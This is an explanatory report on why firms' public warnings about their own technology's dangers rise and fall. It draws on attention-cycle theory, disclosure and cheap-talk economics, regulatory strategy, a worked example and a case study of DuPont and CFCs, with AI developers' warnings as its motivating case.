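# Why firms' public warnings about their own technology's dangers rise and fall

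## How public attention to a danger rises and falls

Companies that make a dangerous technology sometimes warn the public about it, but they seldom keep doing so. Chemical makers, oil companies and, most recently, AI developers have all changed what they say in public about the harm their products could do, in some cases more than once. This is partly because of what companies gain or lose by speaking, and partly because the public comes to care about a danger and then stops caring.

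A company can call for limits on a technology and for more progress in it on the same day. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote on the social network X, "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people." (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.) In a company blog post that day, he wrote, "We believe it is imperative to continue building smarter AI." *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported both statements with some sarcasm, since Altman runs one of the biggest companies building AI. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman's limits would loosen as confidence in safety measures grew. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman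 want AI labs to agree on the limits together, with safeguards required before each step up. Still, two people who each saw a different one of the statements would come away with opposite ideas of what OpenAI thinks is urgent.

In this report, a *warning* is a public statement by a firm, or by its leaders speaking for it, that its own product or technology could do serious harm. Altman's call for limits counts because he justified it by the need to keep people in control of the future. A report by outside scientists doesn't count, however serious the danger it describes. *Extreme risk* is the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or deaths on a comparable scale. A *risk estimate* is the probability that a person or firm puts on a stated harm by a stated date, whether or not anyone publishes it. A firm can therefore have a high risk estimate without giving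 a warning, or warn forcefully when its estimate hasn't changed. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

A firm's warnings could change because of competition, politics, new evidence, or a new risk estimate inside the firm. But public interest in a danger also rises and falls on its own, so some apparent changes in what firms say may only be changes in how many people are listening.

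### Downs's attention cycle

The best-known account of how public attention rises and falls is the economist Anthony Downs's 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*. Downs argued that American public attention seldom stays on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem is serious and unsolved. Interest rises suddenly, holds for a while, and then fades. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle, or attention cycle for short.

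Downs also held that the rise and fall of public attention doesn't depend mainly on how bad the problem is. His example was the environment, which had become a national cause in the United States within a few years. Public attitudes had changed much faster than the air and water had. Some kinds of pollution got worse in the late 1960s, but others were falling because cities had banned burning garbage and households had stopped heating with coal. Downs attributed part of the surge in concern to people expecting a cleaner environment than their parents did.

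He divided the cycle into five stages.

1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups already worry about it, but the public takes little notice. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this point than later, when people had begun to care.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm come next, often after some dramatic event. The public wakes up to the problem and at the same time believes that society can solve it soon, without rearranging anything important.
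3. Then people realise the cost of significant progress. A real solution would take a great deal of money and sacrifices from large groups, and part of the trouble turns out to come from things that millions of people enjoy. With smog, that thing is the car.
4. Public interest gradually declines. Some people lose heart, others find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and others get bored. By then, as Simonpoli (2023) notes in a student guide to the theory, some fresher issue is probably reaching its own moment of alarmed discovery.
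5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in limbo, with occasional spasms of interest. The agencies and programmes that the alarm produced are still there, and parts of the issue can return to the news by attaching themselves to another one.

Downs named three features that make a problem likely to go through the full cycle. First, most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does, so daily life doesn't keep reminding them of it. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem isn't exciting in itself, or no longer is. Downs thought much of the public consumed news as entertainment, so a dull problem would soon lose its place to a more exciting one.

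Environmental problems only partly met these conditions, so he expected interest in them to fade more slowly than usual. Pollution was visible and affected almost everyone. The public could also blame it on a small group of villains, mainly large companies, rather than on its own habits.

Extreme risk from AI meets only some of the conditions. Human extinction has not happened, so nothing in daily life reminds people of the risk, and many people benefit from the technology that creates it. But the subject is not dull, as the conditions require. A more basic mismatch is that Downs built his scheme for continuing harms such as poverty or dirty air, where one can ask whether the problem was easing while attention rose. There is no similar way to check a catastrophe that may happen once or never, and people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about whether the public is paying it too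 much attention or too little.

### Testing the cycle

Downs relied on his own impressions rather than data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, set out to supply the data. They took the 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government recorded in its official manual between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted them by policy area and type. A change could be the creation of a new organisation, the abolition of an old one, or a "succession", in which one body replaces another that did similar work. They reasoned that creating or moving a bureau takes an explicit decision, often a law, while a budget can grow without anyone paying attention.

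Changes in almost every policy area had one clear peak decade. Agriculture and public works peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s, and energy and health in the 1970s. Changes in environmental policy were the most concentrated, with two thirds in the 1970s and none before the 1960s.

Peters and Hogwood then compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls that had asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of the twelve areas that people mentioned, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after. Welfare was the only area where organisational activity peaked first. So official attention seems to follow public attention, sometimes with a lag. Peters and Hogwood concede that decades are a very coarse unit for this. The results would look the same whether the public lost interest in three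 years or in nine.

They also tested Downs's claim that a problem gets more attention after its peak than it did before anyone discovered it. They reported that in five policy areas activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. Their own counts support this in only three of the five areas, defence, international affairs and welfare. Transportation had about 2.2 changes a year before its peak decade (59 from 1933 to 1959) and about 1.8 a year after it (22 from 1970 to mid-1982). Education had its highest count in the last period they covered, so there is no later period to compare. Housing, which isn't among the five, peaked in the 1940s and also slowed down afterwards.

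A better-supported result is that the kind of activity changes over time. In commerce, successions rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s, as the government reworked what it had set up hurriedly during the New Deal. A surge of attention leaves behind organisations whose staff and clients have interests to defend. A firm that issues a warning during a second surge may therefore be addressing regulators that did not exist during the first.

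Peters and Hogwood found that the cycle doesn't describe issues that people have to keep dealing with, such as the Second World War. Attention to the war could not fade through boredom while it continued. If AI began to do severe and continuing damage, the theory would presumably explain little about public attention to it either.

The test closest to the case of AI concerns genetically modified crops, another new technology with powerful makers. In *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, Nisbet and Huge (2006) collected the 767 news and opinion articles on these crops that ran in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004. They recorded what kind of journalist wrote each article and how it framed the subject, for instance as a matter of markets, regulation, ethics, scientific uncertainty or political conflict.

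Coverage rose and fell much as Downs would have predicted. It rose slowly to 31 articles in 1987, fell below twenty a year for most of the 1990s, and then rose sharply to a record in 2000. The decisions that mattered most to the industry's future came during the years of low coverage. In that period the US Food and Drug Administration approved a genetically engineered milk hormone and the first modified tomato, and the share price of Monsanto, the leading seed company, went from $10 to nearly $60.

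An environmental campaign set off the peak. In 2000 activists had Taco Bell taco shells tested at a laboratory, which found traces of StarLink, a modified corn that regulators had approved only as animal feed. The *Washington Post* ran the story on 18 September, and four days later Kraft Foods recalled the shells nationwide. The episode cost StarLink's developer, Aventis, an estimated $100 million, and three of its crop division's senior executives lost their jobs. Still, the subject never became big news, and federal regulation barely changed. Nisbet and Huge counted 155 articles on plant biotechnology in the two papers that year, eight of them on the front page, compared with 234 on climate change, 774 on the Cuban boy Elián González and more than a thousand on the presidential election.

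So a danger can go through Downs's whole cycle and stay obscure, and his essay offers no way to predict this. Nisbet and Huge think it depends on who covers the story. Political and general reporters wrote only about 12 percent of the biotechnology articles from 2000 to 2002, but a quarter of the stem cell articles in 2001, when stem cell research became a national controversy. There are many political reporters, and they look for a fight between two sides. Business and science writers, who did most of the biotechnology coverage, wrote about markets and rules. The debate also stayed inside regulatory agencies, where industry and scientists had the easiest access, so political reporters had little conflict to report. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one technology and two newspapers, and Nisbet and Huge didn't interview the reporters or their sources.

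Like several earlier critics, they also say Downs never explained what drives the cycle, ignored how the definition of a problem affects the attention it gets, and overlooked competition between issues. A 2015 literature review by the political scientists Kuhika Gupta and Hank Jenkins-Smith adds that links between issues can raise or suppress attention to each of them, that five stages may be more than the evidence supports, and that new institutions can keep attention going after the first alarm. The complaint about institutions is only half fair, because Downs did say that agencies outlive the excitement that created them. But he didn't work out that an agency with a budget and a press office can keep a problem in the news, so that the last stage may not look much like a decline in attention.

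Some problems stay in the news for years, as AIDS did in the United States. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, pointed out that theories of public issues mostly describe the first short burst of coverage, not coverage that lasts. Public support for a cause can also outlast alarm, which a count of headlines would not show. In Britain, Clifford and Lowe (1980), in *The Countryside in 1980*, observed that the widespread environmental alarm of a decade earlier had died down while support for the environmental movement remained strong.

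### Limited space and self-feeding belief

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk offered a rival to Downs's account, based on the limited supply of attention. They call newspapers, legislatures and courts "public arenas", each with its own carrying capacity. A front page has room for only so many stories, and a legislature meets on only so many days. Unless an arena's capacity grows, a problem that enters it displaces another. A few problems get a great deal of attention, some get a moderate amount, and the great majority get almost none. Attention also spreads between arenas, as when a newspaper story prompts a hearing and the hearing prompts more stories.

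On this account, public attention to a danger doesn't last for any set length of time. An election or a war can push a danger out of view even if nobody has grown bored with it or considered what addressing it would take. StarLink, for example, came to light weeks before the disputed Florida vote count of 2000. Chance events can also draw attention to a danger. Scientists' claims about global warming got little public notice until the heat and drought of the American summer of 1988.

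An issue needs drama to win a place in public attention and novelty to keep it. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, a later article on the model, describes how advocates have to keep finding new ways to use current events, and how a message that people hear too often saturates the arena and stops working. Anyone who wants to hold the public's attention therefore has a reason to make each warning newer or starker than the last, regardless of whether the danger is growing. The model also implies that a fall in press coverage of AI companies' warnings does not show that the companies have stopped giving them.

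In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how people come to believe in a danger, a subject that neither Downs nor Hilgartner and Bosk cover in much detail. They start from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event more likely the more easily they can think of an example. When a vivid accident gets people talking, the talk makes the accident easier to recall, so the danger seems more plausible and more people talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade.

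Two motives sustain this cycle. People who know little about a subject treat the apparent beliefs of others as information, which is rational for each of them even when the group ends up wrong. People also repeat what seems to be the dominant view to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. Usually both motives are at work, and each strengthens the other, because a person who speaks up only to fit in looks to others like another believer.

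A false claim can spread this way as well as a true one. Kuran and Sunstein's leading cases are Love Canal, a chemical waste site in New York State, and Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. They class the public reaction to both as a costly error, but they also say that such campaigns often do good by getting people to talk about problems that have festered for years. So the presence of a cascade doesn't show whether the danger is real. If a critic shows that fear of AI spread by repetition, that explains the fear but doesn't help settle whether AI poses an extreme risk.

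By their argument, people with a lot of private information may resist a cascade because they have less need to rely on other people's beliefs. A frontier developer has its own test results and knows about models the public has never seen. If its warnings increase with public alarm while its own evidence stays the same, a wish for approval seems a better explanation than learning from the public. This inference is weaker for extinction or permanent loss of control, because even developers have no direct experience of these and may rely on each other's opinions as other people do.

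Companies appear in all these accounts, but none quite describes a firm warning the public about its own technology, as AI developers have done. In Downs's account, the public blames companies for the problem. Kuran and Sunstein say companies can be "availability entrepreneurs", people who try to start a cascade that suits their agenda, but their example is of corporations publicising huge damages awards to build support for changing the law on lawsuits, which is alarm about somebody else's conduct. Nisbet and Huge come nearest to a theory of what a firm should want, and their theory implies that it should keep quiet. Borrowing from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, they argue that those who do well under the existing arrangements gain by keeping the number of participants small, and that dry technical language helps them do it. A chief executive who warns that his product could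 end human control invites legislators, reporters and protesters into decisions that his company had largely to itself. If the biotechnology industry behaved sensibly, a firm needs a motive strong enough to outweigh that disadvantage before it gives such a warning.

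## Why a firm would warn about its own product, or fall silent

A firm usually knows more about its product than its customers, neighbours or regulators do. Economists have built several models of when someone in that position will tell others what they know. Most of these models cover job applicants, shop goods and share prices rather than catastrophes, so their assumptions may not hold for a firm that talks about extreme risk.

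### When talk is cheap

Most warnings from company leaders come in interviews, speeches and blog posts. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so that it proves little by itself. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think such statements can still be worth listening to, because listeners act on them and the speaker then has to live with what the listeners do.

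In one example, a company called Rayco has to give Sally one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. If able people enjoy the demanding job and get bored in the other one, while less able people find the demanding job stressful, Sally gains by telling the truth, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and Rayco will learn nothing.

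Most real speakers fall between these extremes. Thomas Schelling had noted the difference between shared and opposed interests by 1960, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*. Sobel and Crawford (1982) modeled the cases in between in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The sender would like the receiver to believe something slightly different from the truth, and both of them know this. As a result, the sender never reports the exact value, only the range it falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

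A small calculation shows how this could apply to warnings. Suppose a danger can have any level from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and a firm wants the public to think it is 0.1 higher than it is, perhaps because alarm would bring rules that suit the firm. The firm can call the danger "minor" or "serious" (with a bias this large, no finer vocabulary would work), and the public assumes the middle of the range the word covers. The firm switches words at the level where either word would suit it equally well, which is 0.3. At that level, the firm wants the public to believe 0.4. The public would believe 0.15 if it heard "minor" and 0.65 if it heard "serious", and both are 0.25 away from 0.4. The firm therefore calls any danger above 0.3 serious.

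If the firm instead wants the public to think the danger is 0.1 lower than it is, the line moves to 0.7. At a danger of 0.5, a firm that gains from public alarm would warn, while a firm that loses from it would reassure. A single firm could also stop warning while the danger stayed at 0.5 if its interests changed, for instance because it had begun to court nervous customers. A warning from a firm that would rather play the danger down is also stronger evidence of danger, since the firm gives it only when the danger is above 0.7. If either bias reaches 0.25, no dividing line works and the public learns nothing.

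All this assumes that the public knows the direction and size of a firm's bias, which it mostly doesn't for AI developers. Alarm may bring a developer prestige but reduce its sales, and outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger. There is also always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin think people who share a language rarely behave like that. People start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. It is sensible to ask this about an AI developer's warning, but there are too many possible answers.

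### When silence counts as bad news

A seller can lie freely about some things, but lying is harder when a buyer can check the claim later and the law punishes fraud. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what a seller would reveal if it couldn't lie but could keep quiet.

Grossman imagined a seller of boxes that each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, and buyers know this. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, so the seller does best by stating the true number. Grossman found it remarkable that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never come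 back, since such a seller has the most reason to mislead.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer treats anything the salesman leaves out as unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". He noted that games of this kind could also describe a regulated firm that reports to a regulator. Applied to a dangerous technology, the argument is that firms publish their test results even if no law requires it. The firm with the most reassuring results publishes them, then the next safest firm publishes so that nobody groups it with the rest, and so on down to the worst.

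Contrary to this argument, firms do fall silent about dangers they know of, so some of its assumptions must fail.

One condition is that somebody can check the claim. Grossman's example of a claim that is hard to check is a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. A statement that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending human control is much closer to that than to a count of apples, which is easy to check, although the result of a particular safety test may be more like the count. Where buyers can't check quality, Grossman's substitute is a warranty. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will suspect a maker who offers less than full cover. A warranty against human extinction would be worthless because nobody would be left to collect on it.

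Milgrom conceded that his result holds only if the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable items and omits the rest. Hilgartner and Bosk treated public attention as scarce, so a firm that addresses the public is probably closer to this second case than a firm that hands its files to a regulator with the staff to read them.

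Disclosure can also cost a firm money. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure, such as the harm done when rivals learn something useful. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises the result that the higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a firm will share it. In a simple version, a product is worth anything from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood, and buyers who hear nothing assume the average value among the firms that keep quiet. If disclosure costs 10, firms whose product is worth less than 20 stay silent. A firm at exactly 20 ends up with 10 either way, because it has 10 left after the cost if it speaks, and buyers assume 10 if it doesn't. If the cost rises to 20, the cut-off rises to 40. A firm whose product is worth 30 then stops talking about it, though the product hasn't changed.

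Richarson also reports a later result by Verrecchia, that firms with more precise information disclose it more readily because withholding it harms them more. Developers' information about extreme risk is mostly imprecise, which would make it easier for them to stay silent.

A cost of this kind explains why firms keep secrets that rivals could use. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not change the firm's future earnings. In one of his two theories, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no information to share. They therefore can't assume the worst, which lets managers with bad news stay silent. Milgrom had suggested a model along these lines but hadn't built it. The theory seems to fit AI rather well, because the public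 often doesn't know which tests a developer has run on an unreleased model. A rule requiring certain tests would remove some of that uncertainty, making it harder for developers to hide bad results by staying silent, even if they could still choose whether to publish.

Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled firms that can be sued for withholding bad news. Such firms disclose less good news, and their silence can become a favourable sign, because a firm with bad news would have reported it to protect itself. So silence about a danger might mean that things are terrible, middling or fine, depending on what the firm would lose by speaking and how courts treat firms that stay silent.

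In these models, everyone also agrees on what counts as good news, since every buyer prefers more apples to fewer. But if a developer finds that its new AI model can break into well-defended computers, a regulator will see that as bad news, while an investor may see it as proof that the model is powerful. A firm may then publish an alarming result to show investors what its model can do, just as Grossman's seller discloses how many apples he has.

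### Gaining from the rules that follow

A warning can also benefit a firm by prompting government action. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive, for example by supporting rules that burden them more than itself. Salop and Scheffman compare this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive others out and hopes to recover its losses later. Raising rivals' costs pays at once and works even if the rivals stay in business. They also point out that a mandatory product standard might shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm behind it.

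Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms that each produce as much as is profitable at that price. When the small firms' costs go up, they produce less and the price rises. The strategy is profitable if, with the dominant firm's output unchanged, the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, and a 1 percent rise in price cuts demand by half a percent and raises the small firms' output by 1 percent. A rule that adds $9 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by about $4, so the dominant firm gains as long as the rule costs it less than that per unit. The gain shrinks as buyers become more sensitive to price, and disappears if they won't pay any more at all.

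Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, call this the first formal model of the idea, although Oliver Williamson had described a case in 1968. In that case, an industry-wide wage agreement hurt small firms most because they relied more on labour. Hviid and Olczak look at fixed costs, which don't depend on how much a firm produces. These may be more relevant to AI, since a licence or an outside audit could cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one.

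The theory fits imperfectly because the frontier developers are several large rivals, not one giant and many small competitors. Salop and Scheffman show that a rule that burdens all firms equally can still raise the whole industry's profits if newcomers can't easily enter, buyers aren't very sensitive to price, and the cost of producing one more unit rises by more than the average cost. But foreign rivals not covered by the rule could undercut the firms that have to follow it.

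If a firm warns about its product to win rules that hurt its competitors, we would expect it to propose particular rules and resist versions that would hurt it more than them. Critics who accuse AI firms of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, have something like this in mind. But a firm could have this motive whether or not the danger is real. For example, a law requiring good brakes hurts the carmaker with the worst ones, but bad brakes are still dangerous.

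Few people would support a law just because it made a big company richer, so the company needs allies with a better reason. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, named the usual alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the same laws because they would like their legal competitors closed. Yandle writes that he came to the theory after reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He had expected industry to oppose costly rules, but found that its representatives were sometimes afraid he would get rid of the rules. Regulators also had reasons to accept a costly rule if it was simple, because simple rules are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong.

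The story of the bootleggers and Baptists doesn't require anyone to be insincere, since the Baptists mean what they say and the bootleggers can stay silent. It is harder to apply when one person plays both parts, as a chief executive might who fears human extinction and whose company would benefit from a licensing law. DuPont had similarly mixed motives over CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants and spray propellants that destroy stratospheric ozone), since it made them and also stood to sell the substitutes.

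Yandle's theory is more useful than Salop and Scheffman's for explaining reversals, because he asked what makes such an alliance break up. The causes he listed were new technology, population movements, changes in labour and material costs, and new information. His best example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Regulation protected its telephone business and kept it out of neighbouring ones. Once microwave and satellite technology made those businesses more promising, AT&T valued the freedom to enter them more than the protection. Similarly, an AI developer might support strict rules while it is ahead and oppose them once they slow it down, without changing its mind about how dangerous AI is.

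Yandle expected such changes to be gradual, since every regulation is the outcome of an expensive political fight. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". One weakness is that it leaves out voters. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* tries to add them and their anger. The omission is serious for warnings about technology because voters' alarm can come and go within a few years, as Downs argued, even if organised interests may change slowly.

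### Other gains and losses

A warning can help a firm hire. People who worry about a technology may agree to build it only at a firm that shares the worry, and few people can do the most advanced work in AI. A warning can also lead employees to leave if they take it seriously enough.

Investors may take talk of danger as a sign that the product is powerful or that governments will soon restrict it. A firm that wants to sell shares to the public must by law describe the risks in its prospectus, so those warnings are poor evidence of what it would have said voluntarily.

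Talk of catastrophe probably appeals less to customers. A bank choosing software wants it to work and not embarrass anyone. Firms also risk lawsuits whether or not they warn, since an old warning can help a plaintiff prove that the firm knew of a danger, and the lack of one can support a claim that it should have told people.

A firm may also need the government's goodwill to win contracts, build data centres or export its products. A warning may earn goodwill from a government that wants safeguards, but lose it with one that wants rapid development. An election can therefore change the consequences of warning for every firm in a country at once.

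A firm's leaders may warn about its product simply because they want to prevent harm. But an executive who is privately frightened may still keep quiet, either to stay on good terms with officials or because he thinks that publicizing the technology's power would make others hurry to build it.

### A worked example

These motives fit into one line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the firm's risk estimate, *a* the weight it gives to averting the harm, *G* its strategic gain from a warning and *L* its loss from one. The firm warns when

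*a·p* + *G* − *L* > 0.

The numbers below are only for illustration, with *a* fixed at 20.

| What has happened | *p* | *a·p* | *G* | *L* | Total | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Warns |
| Warnings become more costly | 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −1 | Stays silent |
| They stay costly, and the risk estimate doubles | 0.20 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Warns |
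| They stay costly, and the strategic gain rises instead | 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Warns |

In the second row, the firm falls silent even though its risk estimate hasn't changed. It can start warning again because it has become more worried or because it has found a new advantage in warning. An outsider who hears only the warning can't tell which, and so can't infer *p* from it.

Equivalently, the firm warns when *p* is above (*L* − *G*)/*a*. This threshold increases from 0.05 to 0.15 when the loss rises. Even someone who knew *a*, *G* and *L* could learn from the firm's choice only whether *p* was above or below the threshold. If *G* is bigger than *L*, the firm warns whatever it believes, so the warning is not evidence of danger.

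The yes-or-no rule also ignores how strong a warning is, but it helps show how the four causes differ. Competition (what rivals, customers, investors and potential staff will reward or punish) and politics (how governments and voters will respond) both affect *G* and *L*. Politics can also lower *a*, because a warning averts little harm if nobody in power will act on it.

Evidence means new facts, such as a test result or an accident. It usually changes *p*, but it can also reduce *L*, because after a public accident, a firm that admits the danger is telling people what they already know. The last cause is a change in the risk estimate itself, which is separate from evidence because either can change without the other. A firm's leaders may reconsider an old argument and become more worried without any new facts, or new leaders who always thought the danger was greater may take over. Conversely,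 a shocking test result may not change *p* if the firm had expected it.

### Four comparisons

Outsiders can't observe a firm's private risk estimate, but they can compare statements made under conditions where some of the terms are the same.

A firm's risk estimate is presumably the same whoever is listening, so comparing what it tells different audiences at about the same time can suggest what else affects its statements. If a chief executive tells legislators that AI might kill everyone, and a week later talks to investors only about growth, the likely reason is how each audience can help or harm the firm. This doesn't show which audience heard the franker account, or even that he misled anyone, because legislators ask about danger and investors ask about revenue. The comparison is weaker if two different executives spoke, since they may disagree about the risk.

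Another approach is to compare different firms at the same date. Firms in one country have the same government and can read the same published research. If they all go quiet within a few months of an election, politics is a plausible cause. If only one goes quiet, it makes more sense to look at its finances, leadership or unpublished test results. But politics, public evidence and the intensity of competition across the industry can all change in the same month, which makes their effects hard to separate. Firms also copy each other, so five developers that say the same thing may not have judged independently, as Kuran and Sunstein's work on cascades suggests.

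A firm usually warns about several dangers, and it may drop some while keeping others. An AI developer might stop mentioning extinction but keep warning about job losses and foreign hackers. A general fear of bad publicity wouldn't explain that. Something particular to extreme risk must have changed, perhaps that officials had begun to scoff at it while still welcoming talk of hackers. But the evidence may also have changed, and differently for each danger, so one has to check the evidence on each before blaming politics. Sometimes reporters simply asked about something else.

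People most often compare a firm's words with its costly actions, such as delaying a profitable product, paying for safety research it can't sell, or accepting inspections that could stop a launch. Economists call such an action a costly signal if someone with different beliefs or abilities would not find it worth copying. In the worked example, where *a* is 20, an action that costs the firm 3 and brings no strategic gain makes sense only if *p* is above 0.15. Outsiders don't know *a*, so they can infer only a rough minimum for *a·p*, the firm's overall concern, and not for *p*, its risk estimate.

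Some actions that hurt a firm also bring it hidden gains. A firm may delay a model because it lacks the computing power to serve it, and then describe the delay as caution. Continuing to build despite a warning proves less than critics tend to suppose, because a firm that thinks disaster quite likely may keep going if it believes its rivals would carry on without it. Stopping alone would then hurt the firm a lot and prevent little harm. A fairer test may be whether the firm supports binding limits on every developer, including itself, at a time when they would hurt it. Even that isn't conclusive, because in Salop and Scheffman's model a burden shared equally by all firms can sometimes raise all their profits.

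## DuPont and CFCs, 1974 to 1992

DuPont, an American chemical company and the largest producer of CFCs, opposed new limits on them for twelve years. In September 1986 it began to support limits on all producers, and eighteen months later it promised to stop making CFCs. Asking for binding limits on its own product made DuPont look sincere, but it also expected to profit from CFC substitutes, and people who have studied the case still disagree about how much that mattered.

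### A promise and a campaign against regulation

CFCs are very stable, and by 1974 the British scientist James Lovelock had worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. That year the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that the gases drift up to the stratosphere and break down there, releasing chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Less ozone means more ultraviolet light at ground level. At a press conference, the two chemists warned that losing even 10 percent of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

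In 1972, DuPont invited other manufacturers to a meeting on the ecology of CFCs, noting that nearly a billion pounds of the gases escaped each year. This wasn't a public warning, since DuPont was writing to other manufacturers. Nineteen companies later set up a joint research programme, which eventually spent at least $20 million.

After Molina and Rowland's paper, DuPont publicly promised to stop producing CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment" (quoted in Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). DuPont first made this promise in 1974, according to *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019), and it ran a similar one as an advertisement in the *New York Times* in June 1975.

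DuPont's promise was barely a warning. The company conceded that CFCs might be dangerous only to say that nobody had shown it yet, and it left itself to judge which research was credible and which threats were significant. The promise cost DuPont nothing in the short run, so outsiders had good reason to discount it, although they could hold the company to it later.

Meanwhile, DuPont campaigned against early regulation. It asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for research that it and other companies were funding. A spokesman said CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont* (1997) says a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman in July 1975 calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". Maxwell and Briscoe describe the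 chairman at the time, Irving Shapiro, as a lawyer who thought simply resisting environmental laws was bad strategy. They say he sent a senior colleague to help draft the toxic chemicals law of 1976. The two accounts are compatible, since DuPont supported several general environmental laws while fighting particular rules on its own products.

Consumers moved faster than the federal government. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays (NJIT, *Additional Dates of Interest*). Other consumer goods companies followed Johnson Wax, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's theory but advised the government to wait before regulating. Federal agencies proposed phasing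 out CFCs in aerosols a month later anyway, and a ban on most such uses followed in 1978.

The evidence that set off this first turn was still theoretical, and it was customers and politicians who cut DuPont's sales. Most European governments didn't follow the American ban, so producers such as Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and the other American producers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban. The ban also left them with more factories than they needed, and for over a decade they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation. DuPont concluded that activists had frightened the public into a policy that the science didn't support.

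### The lull of the early 1980s

In 1979 the Academy predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded in 1980 by proposing to extend controls from sprays to other uses, such as refrigeration, and eventually to ban CFCs. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to fight the proposal. The Alliance was hardly needed, because Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, disliked new regulation, and Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the predicted loss to between 2 and 4 percent.

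The public had also lost interest once CFCs disappeared from American spray cans. This only partly fits Downs's attention cycle, in which people lose interest after they see how much a solution would cost. Replacing CFCs in sprays was cheap, since a pump or another propellant would do, and many people may have thought the problem was over. CFCs were still used in refrigerators, car air conditioners, foams and electronics, where they were harder to replace.

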